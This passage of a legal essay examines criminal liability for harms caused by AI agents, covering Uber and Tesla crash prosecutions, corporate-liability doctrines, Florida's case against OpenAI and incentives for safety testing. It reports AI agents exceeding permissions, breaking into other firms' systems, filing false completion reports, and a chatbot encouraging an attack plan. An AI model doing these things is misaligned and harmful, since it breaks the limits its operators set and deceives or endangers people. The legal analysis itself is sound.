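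A system's benefits also affect whether deploying it is a crime. Gless and colleagues would apply stricter standards to a robot toy than to a self-driving car. Under that approach, the ventilator shop has a fairly weak case, because an agent that saves it some wages does little for the public.

The main objection is that nobody has decided which AI risks society accepts. Legislatures have at least tried to do this for cars, by setting speed limits and requiring licences and insurance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. No parliament has set a comparable standard for false reports by an ordering agent. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable", but the provider makes that judgement. Gless and colleagues concede that each society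 must choose for itself whether to exempt such risks from punishment, and until it does, a prosecutor or judge has to make the choice after somebody has died.

They also suggest that robots might one day become a normal risk of life, like a falling tree in a forest, as search engines arguably already have. This is less convincing because, although AI agents have become common very quickly, a patient can avoid a forest but has no say in what software a medical supplier uses.

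### The people behind the wheel

The defendants in the best-known prosecutions over automated systems were drivers. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

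The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing the road away from a crossing. The company had also cut the safety staff in each car from two to one, although people who supervise automation are well known to stop paying attention.

In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and gave almost no explanation. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. In Arizona, endangerment requires recklessness, a worse state of mind than negligence, but does not require proof that the defendant caused a death.

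In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when it left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit another car, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Data from the car showed that he had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023.

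Neither case went to a full trial, so we don't know how a jury would have applied the law to a known flaw. The cases do suggest that prosecutors find drivers easiest to charge. A driver has one simple duty and there may be a video of them neglecting it, while the decisions that made the system dangerous are spread among engineers and managers who each knew some of the facts. The CPS notes a similar difficulty in England, where prosecutors cannot add together several people's carelessness to convict one of them of gross negligence manslaughter.

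The medical supplies shop might also have an employee in Vasquez's position. If it pays a clerk to approve 200 entries a day and the clerk misses a false one that leads to a death, the clerk is the person most directly involved in that death. An English prosecutor would have little chance of convicting the clerk for one lapse of attention, but might have a better chance if the clerk had been approving entries for months without reading them.

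### Chatbots and agents

No prosecutor appears to have charged a developer or a deployer's manager over a crime that an AI agent committed without being told to. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains why such a case would be difficult, using the example of a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and an agent that then sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The agent cannot have a guilty mind in law. Krook concludes that the user and the developer are not liable either, because the user did not intend the crime and the developer did not foresee it.

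The point about the developer is out of date for known failures, because developers have known for years that agents sometimes pursue a goal by means nobody authorised. *Forms of Robot Liability* mentions a drone that was trained to stay inside a circle but learned to leave it, because somebody carried it back in whenever it did. But foreseeing this sort of behaviour is not the same as intending a fraud, and Krook is right that crimes requiring intention will often not apply.

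The main English hacking offence, for example, requires the accused to intend to gain access and to know that it is unauthorised, and the American equivalents generally require intentional access. The researchers whose models entered other companies' systems in July 2026 had good reason to know that agents can exceed their permissions. That might make someone reckless, but these offences require more than recklessness. Krook would instead impose strict liability on users who run "common knowledge risks". This would make the publication of a failure matter a great deal, but it would also punish people who had never heard of the failure, which the House of Lords refused to do in *R v G*.

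Prosecutors have had more success against users. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot on the Replika app told him his plan was "very wise". He received a nine-year sentence in 2023. Krook notes that the judge did not focus on Replika's liability.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, expanded an investigation of OpenAI to cover possible criminal charges before suing the company in June, according to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. The lawsuit followed two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI says that its models repeatedly encouraged both people to seek help and that it has cooperated with the police, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe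 into possible user harm*. Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI so far.

WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that in September Uthmeier said he would also push for new criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. He may want them because existing aiding and abetting law generally requires intent to help with the crime. Knowing that some of its millions of users are planning violence does not by itself mean that a company intends to help them.

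On 3 December 2026 a coalition of American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, urging them to do more to stop people using chatbots to plan gun violence, according to AP's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). If an executive reads one of these letters and then weakens the safeguards, the letter could be used in court as evidence of recklessness. It would be much weaker evidence against an executive who kept good safeguards that a determined user got past.

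## Can a company be convicted for what its AI system did?

If the ventilator patient dies, the prosecutor could charge the shop instead of its manager. A company has no mind of its own, so courts usually convict it only if somebody who worked for it committed the crime. When an AI agent makes the fatal false entry, there may be no such person, because the agent cannot commit a crime and the people working with it may have done nothing worse than fail to read a document.

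Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by learning machines whose manufacturers could not predict or control them. The gap should be narrower for a known failure, since people at the company could at least have expected that type of failure. How far this helps a prosecutor depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. (Germany avoids the problem by not convicting companies at all, although it can fine them under administrative law.)

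### Employees' crimes in the United States

Under American federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in *New York Central v. United States* (1909), in which railway managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. The rule covers junior employees and even those disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent joined an illegal boycott of suppliers after his superiors had told him not to, and the appeal court still upheld Hilton's conviction.

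Under this rule, a company can be convicted for crimes committed by a wide range of people, but one of them must have committed a crime. If the manager read the system card, realised that a patient could die and left the agent unchecked, the manager may have been reckless, in which case the shop would be guilty too. If no employee knew of the danger, a prosecutor could at most try to prove negligent homicide, and only in states that have that offence.

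Many states are stricter about whose conduct can make a company guilty. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence. A false report by software is not an offence, so a prosecutor could not satisfy this rule by showing that a manager ignored a clinic's complaint and recklessly tolerated the AI agent's false reports.

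Knowledge may also be divided among employees. One employee has read the system card, another has noticed missing parcels, and a third knows that a patient is waiting for a ventilator part. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports that the law required. The appeal court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew.

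Other courts have been wary of this idea, which lawyers call collective knowledge. In a 2010 civil fraud case, *United States v. Science Applications International*, a federal appeal court refused to let a jury find that a company had guilty knowledge by adding together what innocent employees knew. The idea fits recklessness especially badly, because recklessness involves a decision to run a risk, and three people who each know one harmless fact have not made that decision. A system card makes it less necessary to combine what different employees know, because anyone at the shop who reads it will know both about the system's failures and what ventilators are for.

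### The supermarket president

The person in charge of a company can also be convicted of the company's offence. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration told him about insanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. The agency found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse the following year, wrote to him about it in January 1972, and found more signs of rodents that March. Acme pleaded guilty to holding food in contaminated conditions. Park went to trial and said he had left the matter to dependable subordinates, but the jury convicted him and the court fined him $250.

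The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). The prosecution had to prove that Park had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so, but not that he meant harm or knew of the violation. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. The Philadelphia warning still helped the prosecution because it undermined his claim that he could rely on the same people to keep the Baltimore warehouse clean.

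*Park* mainly concerns food, drugs and medical devices, which limits its use against AI executives. Some diagnostic software is a medical device, so the head of a company that sold it in breach of the device rules could be at risk of prosecution. The ventilator shop's manager probably could not be prosecuted this way, because the part was never sent out, and that delay did not make it contaminated or mislabelled.

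### Senior managers in England

English law used to require fault much higher up a company than American federal law did. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop ran out of washing powder at its advertised reduced price and charged a customer the full price. The branch manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that his mistake was not Tesco's, because only people near the top of the company could represent its "directing mind and will". Large companies were therefore harder to convict than small ones, whose owners often made such mistakes themselves.

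Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in 2023 and extended the change to other offences in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the business. The person who runs a company with one medical supplies shop would qualify, but the manager of one branch in a national chain might not.

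The senior manager must still have committed the offence. Under *Rose*, the case about the optometrist, a manager who never opened the system card would very probably not be guilty of manslaughter, so the shop would not be guilty through that manager. The newer English offence of failing to prevent fraud does not solve this problem, because it requires a fraud by an associated person, such as an employee, and software is not a person. It also applies only to large organisations.

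Corporate manslaughter is a more promising charge. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had asked the company for lights to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had dismissed the idea. The prosecution of the company failed in 1990 because the case against the senior individuals failed, and prosecutors could not legally combine different people's failings to convict the company.

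Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, the prosecution no longer has to prove that an individual was guilty. It has to prove that the way the company organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care, and that senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The duty can arise from supplying goods, so the Act could cover the shop. The jury may consider anything it thinks relevant, which could include a system card. If nobody at the shop read the card's safety warnings about its software, a prosecutor could argue that the shop was badly organised. To count as gross, though, the breach must fall far below what anyone could reasonably expect of the shop.

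| Route to a conviction | Whose fault or knowledge counts | How a documented failure helps the prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's crime (US federal law) | Any employee acting in the job | A good deal, if that employee knew of it |
| Collective knowledge (US, disputed) | Several employees together | Mainly for crimes that require knowledge |
| Responsible officer (*Park*) | An officer with power to correct the violation | It undermines the excuse of having delegated the job |
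| Senior manager's crime (England) | One senior manager | Mainly if that manager knew of it |
| Corporate manslaughter (UK) | Senior management as a whole | It can show that the company was badly organised |

### Ford and the 41 days

In August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind on a highway in northern Indiana. The car caught fire, killing three teenagers, Judy, Lyn and Donna Ulrich. A grand jury charged Ford with three counts of reckless homicide, which carried a maximum total fine of $30,000. In *Grimshaw*, a civil jury had already found that Ford knew the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable.

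Ford argued that a company could not commit homicide, but the judge allowed the case to continue. Timing was a bigger problem for the prosecution, because Ford had designed and sold the car before the state's new reckless homicide law took effect. The relevant version of the law had been in force for only 41 days when the girls died, so the prosecution had to prove that Ford was reckless in failing to warn owners or repair their cars during those 41 days.

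At the trial, *State v. Ford Motor Company* (1980), a former Ford executive testified that the company had put cost before safety. The judge kept out most of Ford's internal documents, including many crash tests of Pintos from other years. Ford's lawyers said that the Pinto was comparable to other small cars of its time. They also said that the Ulrichs' car had been almost stationary when the van hit it at about 50 miles per hour, and that such a crash would have ruptured the tank of many other cars. The prosecution said the difference in speed was much smaller. Ford also pointed out that it had announced a recall in June 1978 and was working on it when the girls died. The Ulrichs' recall notice arrived months after the crash.

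The jury acquitted Ford after four days. The prosecution had to argue a narrow case, about what Ford did in one summer, without much of its best evidence of what Ford knew. The verdict therefore does not mean that a company can safely sell a product it knows to be dangerous.

A company that operates AI software would find some of Ford's arguments harder to use. Ford had to trace more than a million cars and get them into garages, but a developer can often change or withdraw an online model within hours, and the ventilator shop can switch off its agent the same day. If a company leaves a dangerous system running for 41 days after a serious complaint, the delay could be good evidence of recklessness. A prosecutor would still have to prove causation, and the company could argue, much as Ford did, that the victim would have died anyway.

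American companies have since been convicted of homicide over known hazards. The electricity company PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after a worn hook on a very old transmission line broke and started the fire that destroyed Paradise, California. But no machine acted on its own in that case, and many people had the job of maintaining the line.

### When software does an employee's job

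Under the criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses an unwitting human being to commit a crime is treated as having committed it. Krook gives the old example of Saunders, who handed his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and passed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child, and his wife was innocent. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has suggested treating an AI system as an innocent agent when somebody uses it as an instrument.

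This works well when a manager sets up an agent to defraud customers, but it does little for known failures. Saunders was guilty because he meant to kill, whereas a shop that lets its agent make mistakes does not mean anyone to die. Krook is more concerned with agents that hire people through online job sites. An agent could split a terrorist plot into errands, such as buying fertiliser and renting storage, and give each to someone who doesn't know about the others. If no user intended the crime, responsibility can be traced from the innocent helpers only as far as the software.

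Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would treat the software as part of the company. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) borrows an argument from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who suggested that a notebook could be part of a forgetful man's mind if he relied on it as other people rely on memory. Diamantis argues that an algorithm can be part of a company's mind in a similar way. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he proposes holding a company responsible for an algorithm's conduct if it controls the algorithm and seeks to benefit from it. *Employed Algorithms* (2023) compares such software to employees, for whose misconduct companies are already liable. Without a rule like this, a company could reduce its criminal exposure by replacing its staff with software.

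The ventilator shop seems to meet both conditions, since it decides what the agent may do and saves money by using it. The false entry would then be the shop's own act. It is much less clear whether the shop also had a guilty mind. If the agent's records showed that no courier had collected the part, a prosecutor might argue that the shop "knew" this, just as the man with the notebook knows what is written there. That would be a drastic change, because the shop could have guilty knowledge of a particular false report that no human had seen, and it would hardly matter whether anyone had documented this type of failure before.

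Krook describes five situations, ranging from a misaligned agent to a network of agents working together, and considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and any human helper would be criminally liable in each. Of the 20 results, Krook counts one clear case of liability (a user who sets out to commit a crime), ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. The last figure makes the gap in liability look larger than it is, because five of them concern the AI agent itself, which nobody can prosecute in any of the situations.

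Krook expects negligence to become more relevant as the dangers of AI agents become more widely known, since an ordinary person would then foresee more of them. Krook is writing about users, but the point applies at least as well to companies, which have more reason to keep up with reports of these dangers. Krook also notes that a developer's internal tests and red-teaming (attacks by its own testers) could show that it knew its model might help with particular crimes. A developer that knew this and added no safeguards could be negligent, though courts are reluctant to convict anyone for a failure to act. Most large developers add safeguards, so a real case would more often be about whether they were good enough.

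Krook also suggests using systems intentionality, a theory developed in Australia by the law professor Elise Bant. On this theory, a company's systems, policies and practices show what it intends, so a court need not find one guilty employee. Krook relies on *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil case about a college that recruited students through outside agents. To increase enrolments, the college removed checks meant to stop agents from enrolling unsuitable students, although it knew the risk. The High Court of Australia upheld a finding of unconscionable conduct. A company would be in a similar position if it saved money by switching off a safeguard against a documented AI failure, but Krook accepts that using the theory in criminal law would require legislation.

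### Fairness and excessive caution

When a company is fined, its shareholders pay, and sometimes its employees and customers do too, though most of them had nothing to do with the offence. The same is true of civil damages, but those go to a victim who needs them and do not make anyone a criminal. A conviction is meant to express blame, and if every employee behaved reasonably and the agent failed anyway, it is hard to say what the company is being blamed for.

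This objection is strongest against strict criminal liability. Krook would impose it on developers whose agents create systemic risks to society, by analogy with chemical companies that pollute rivers. But Krook concedes that jailbreaks still work after many years of research into stopping them. A chemical company can usually keep its waste out of a river, whereas a developer might be able to obey this law only by not releasing a model. The objection is much weaker against corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross breach.

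Criminal fines can also make companies too careful. In the negligence example, a second check costing $50,000 a year was not worth buying, because it would prevent at most one $400,000 injury every 20 years. Suppose the shop has to compensate every victim and also pay an $800,000 fine for each injury, whether or not it was careless. The remaining injuries would then cost it an average of $60,000 a year, so it would buy the second check. It would be spending $50,000 a year to prevent at most $20,000 of harm a year, and its customers would probably pay for that.

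If only one in three injuries is traced to the shop, its expected payments fall from $60,000 to $20,000, which equals the harm it causes. Economists have long used this reasoning to defend heavy fines for offences that are hard to detect. It is a reasonable argument for punishing a company that conceals its agent's failures, but a weak one when a shop keeps good logs and reports its own mistakes.

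Conviction can also destroy a company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen largely collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into Enron. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. A prosecutor may therefore hesitate to charge an AI company that hospitals and governments depend on, which leaves the smaller businesses that deploy its systems as easier targets.

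### Florida and OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further than any other American prosecutor to test whether a company can be guilty because of what its chatbot said. He announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026, citing harm to children and the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to WTXL, a local television station. He opened a criminal investigation on 21 April (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). His office later widened it to cover the murders of two University of South Florida doctoral students, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT (WLRN, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*).

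Uthmeier relies on a Florida law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally guilty. He said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). That is doubtful, because a person who answered the gunman's questions would normally be guilty only if they meant to help him commit the crime.

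The subpoenas suggest that investigators are looking for human fault. Investigators demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, with the date of every change since March 2024. They also demanded organisation charts from three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. These documents could show who was responsible for a safeguard and whether somebody weakened it. That would help a prosecutor far more than general evidence that chatbots sometimes help violent people.

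On 1 June Uthmeier filed a civil suit against five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state argues that OpenAI should have known what damage its chatbot would cause, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). Proving this would help establish negligence, but it would not be enough to convict the company of a crime that requires intent.

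OpenAI moved the suit to federal court, where it went before Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). By 10 September, the federal court had sent the suit back to state court because it lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a breach of federal law (Mealey's legal news service, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

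On 8 September, Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies. They could apply to any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime, including a business with "practical control" over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's business in Florida. Uthmeier's justification, quoted in FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026), sounds much like Diamantis's test: "They design, they control, and they significantly profit from these AI chatbots".

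The proposal could affect deployers as well as developers, since a shop that chooses its agent's safety settings arguably has practical control over them. Much depends on what the law would require a company to have known. Uthmeier has said that his investigators are asking how aware executives were of the chatbot's behaviour, but his office had not published a draft of the law when he announced it. If the final version requires awareness of a particular danger, a documented failure will be valuable evidence, but if it requires no fault at all, the documents will mainly affect the size of the fine. Either way, the US Constitution would prevent Florida from applying a new crime to the 2025 shooting. Prosecutors in the Pinto case faced a less strict version of this timing problem.

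On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction in the civil case. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The motion cites the Hugging Face break-in, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. It also relies on a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by AI models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

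In its motion, the state uses OpenAI's own warnings against it. It argues that the company's leaders, by publicly supporting a slowdown, "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". But supporting an industry-wide slowdown is different from agreeing to stop alone. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies that covered every AI company. These incidents are good evidence that OpenAI knows its agents can exceed their permissions. They are less relevant to the harm to children and the shooting that started the case, which involved a chatbot answering questions.

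So far the courts have decided only which court should hear the civil suit. No court appears to have ruled on the injunction or on whether OpenAI broke any law, and Florida has not announced criminal charges against the company or its executives. OpenAI has also asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State University shooting. Those suits will not settle whether OpenAI committed a crime, even if they succeed, because the claimants do not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to help a murderer.

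## Does liability for known flaws discourage companies from looking for them?

The best evidence against an AI company is often its own documents. A system card can defeat the development-risk defence and give the developer's customers constructive knowledge of a failure. Internal test results can support punitive damages or a charge of recklessness, but a developer that never ran the tests has no results to produce. Courts that treat a published failure as a known one may therefore reward companies that avoid finding failures or don't disclose them.

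### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Suppose a developer suspects that its agent has a flaw nobody has reported. If the developer did nothing, the flaw would cause $10 million of harm, but the victims would have so little evidence that they could recover only $2 million. Tests costing $500,000 would let the developer halve the harm to $5 million, but the victims' lawyers could demand the results and use them to recover $4 million. Testing would therefore prevent $5 million of harm but leave the developer, which would pay $4.5 million in total instead of $2 million, $2.5 million worse off.

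The incentive not to look is much weaker if outsiders have already documented the failure. If published research let victims recover 60 per cent of their losses anyway, staying ignorant would cost the developer $6 million and testing would be cheaper. Developers can now gain little by not checking whether AI agents ever make false reports. But a developer might still gain by not measuring how often its own agent makes them, or by not looking for failures that nobody has described.

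Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look for risks, and lawsuits give them another. A record of careful testing can help a company prove that it took reasonable care, but it can also help claimants prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. The same problem has arisen in litigation over toxic chemicals. Ramakrishnan thinks it may be worse for AI, because makers of cars and chemicals at least face regulators who can demand tests or recalls. The problem also matters more for AI, because society depends on AI companies to discover what their newest models can do.

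Strict liability would not solve this. Evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, and evidence of causation would become even more valuable to claimants. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights. If a criminal uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims can trace the attack more easily to an online service that keeps logs than to a copy on the criminal's own computer. The developer therefore has a reason to release the weights, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, it at least has to worry that a jury would find that choice careless.

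Litigation also gives developers reasons to test. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, his parents allege that OpenAI "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week". OpenAI's answer relies on its testing and its published safety scorecard. Without any testing, a company's answer would have been much weaker. Even so, a claimant who complains that a test was never run has to show what it would have found, which is difficult.

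An essay from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author strongly favours AI liability, concedes that liability is also a poor way to fund safety research, because the research is largely a public good. A developer that discovers a new type of failure pays to find it, while its competitors can read the result for free.

### Deployers have less to gain from ignorance

The ventilator shop cannot stop the developer from publishing a system card, and failing to read the card will rarely help the shop in a negligence case. (Not having read a warning helps a defendant more in a criminal case, unless the defendant was wilfully blind.) The shop therefore has less incentive than the developer to avoid learning about flaws.

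A deployer can still learn how often the system fails in its own business. A manager who compares the agent's entries with courier receipts may find false ones and then have to act on them. But where that comparison takes little effort, a deployer that never makes it is careless anyway, so it gains little by not looking.

The shop might be more reluctant to tell the developer what it found, because an email reporting 25 false entries would prove that the shop knew about them. It would also mean that the developer knew. If both companies avoid writing such things down, the developer loses its best source of information about real use, other shops aren't warned, and those shops' patients lose evidence that the failure was foreseeable.

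### Safety updates in English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has suggested that a company may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has previously sent out updates to deal with risks of harm. A&O Shearman points out that, under that approach, a developer could increase its own exposure to liability by trying to protect people.

The Taskforce relies on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which a company said thieves had taken its access to a large amount of bitcoin. The Court of Appeal held that the developers of the bitcoin software arguably owed duties to bitcoin owners, because the developers controlled the software and actively corrected its errors. The court decided only that the argument was strong enough to go to trial, and the trial never took place.

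A&O Shearman replies that stopping updates would carry its own risks. A court might find a duty anyway, and failing to update could then breach it. Unrepaired software is also more likely to hurt somebody and lead to a claim. This is a good answer for the company that sells the ordering agent, since a court would probably find that it owed a duty with or without updates. It is less reassuring for a volunteer who maintains free software and might owe no duty if they never updated it. A court could reduce the problem by treating updates as evidence that a developer controls its product, which is usually obvious already, and not as a promise to keep repairing it.

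### Evidence from software security, cars and medicine

The most direct evidence comes from companies that have suffered cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. Of the 23 lawyers asked, none always encouraged investigators to write a final report on a breach, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to record "all the screw ups". When lawyers did allow a report, they often edited it heavily, and one asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs".

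According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, some lawyers told researchers that even before anything had gone wrong, they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities. That is uncomfortably close to discouraging a frank system card.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are or exactly what causes them. Many of the lawyers also worked mainly on breaches and depended on insurers for business, so they may have been unusually cautious. Still, the interviews are strong evidence that fear of litigation can stop companies from writing down what went wrong.

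The car industry provides evidence for both sides. In 2014 General Motors began recalling millions of cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. A compensation fund later linked the fault to 124 deaths. A 2008 company presentation told employees to avoid words such as "defect", and an investigation by the lawyer Anton Valukas found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers did not want any. But a lawsuit by the family of Brooke Melton, who died in 2010, helped to expose the fault. An engineer working for the family discovered that General Motors had changed the switch without changing its part number. Ramakrishnan cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private litigants had directly helped to start car recalls.

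Fear of being sued seems to affect doctors' openness about errors less than one might expect. Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed more than 2,600 American and Canadian doctors in 2006 and found similar attitudes to telling patients about errors, although Canadian doctors face fewer lawsuits. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims against the University of Michigan's hospitals fell by about a third after the hospitals began admitting mistakes and offering compensation. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but it did not cause the surge in lawsuits that many lawyers would have predicted.

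No published study appears to have measured whether liability makes AI companies test less or publish less. Developers kept publishing long system cards throughout 2026 while dozens of lawsuits were pending, but nobody outside the companies can count the tests they decided not to run. California has also required some of this disclosure since January 2026, so the system cards do not show what companies would publish voluntarily.

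### Keeping later repairs out of evidence

American courts already have a rule intended to stop lawsuits from discouraging repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or, since 1997, a product defect. At least 42 states have evidence codes modelled on the federal rules (McQuillan 2023, *Limiting Limited Liability*). If the shop started checking courier receipts after the patient's injury, the patient could not use the new check to prove earlier carelessness. The patient could mention it if the shop claimed that no such check was possible.

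Federal courts disagree about how far the rule extends. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance* (2007), a woman suffered permanent damage to her toe after using a cooling device continuously, and the maker later warned customers not to use it for more than 12 hours a day. The appeal court excluded the new warning as evidence and called the maker's reason for adding it irrelevant. In *In re Davol* (2021), about a hernia implant, an Ohio federal judge held that the rule protects only changes connected to the injury. McQuillan prefers the second approach. The first would protect almost any later update that improved an AI agent's safety, even if the developer made it for an unrelated reason.

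California's rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), a vehicle had plunged 500 feet into a canyon, and the maker later changed the gearbox from aluminium to iron. The Supreme Court of California allowed the jury to hear about the change because the claim included strict liability. It thought it "manifestly unrealistic" that a mass producer would leave a product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep this evidence out of one trial. That reasoning suits a developer with millions of users. Justice Clark's dissent pointed out that car makers change their models every year for many reasons, and jurors may mistake an ordinary change for an admission of a defect. This objection also has some force, particularly for AI developers, who change their models even more often.

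The rule does fairly little harm to victims, because an expert can still testify that a precaution was available. But it gives little protection to a company deciding whether to look for flaws. It does not cover a system card published before the injury, and most courts apply it only to the repair a company makes after an accident, not to its investigation. Texas protects companies even less. The state's rule, reproduced in Texas Evidence's *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, allows a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect to be admitted as proof of the defect. If a developer emails its Texas customers about false completion reports, a claimant may therefore be able to use the email as evidence.

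### Privilege for safety reviews

Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain documents from the other side in a lawsuit. It generally covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. A developer could try to withhold safety test results under these rules by having its lawyers commission the tests. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* warns that some courts have become sceptical when companies use this approach for reports on data breaches.

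A special privilege for safety reviews would be more dependable. In the example of the undiscovered flaw, the developer would pay a fifth of $5 million plus the cost of the tests, or $1.5 million, so it would be better off testing. The victims' uncompensated losses would be $4 million, which is half as much as if the developer never tested, but four times as much as if it tested and had to disclose the results. A privilege therefore leaves victims better off only if the company would not have looked for the flaw without it.

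Schwarcz and colleagues propose making a company's investigation of a cyberattack confidential, whether or not it involves lawyers, while requiring the company to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) explains that this protection would not cover security measures taken before the incident. A similar rule for AI could encourage companies to investigate frankly after an agent breaks into another company's systems. It would not encourage testing before release, which is Ramakrishnan's main concern.

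A smaller reform would let a company report to the government without losing any privilege it already had. Congress included such provisions in cybersecurity laws of 2015 and 2022. They take little from victims, who could not have seen the privileged material if the company had not reported it.

### Safe harbours for companies that disclose

A safe harbour protects a defendant that meets set conditions. The federal proposal closest to this problem is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would give developers immunity from some civil claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the developers publish model documentation and keep it up to date, including when they discover new failure modes. It does not appear to have become law. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given developers certified by independent bodies a defence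 against some injury claims, but it stalled in committee.

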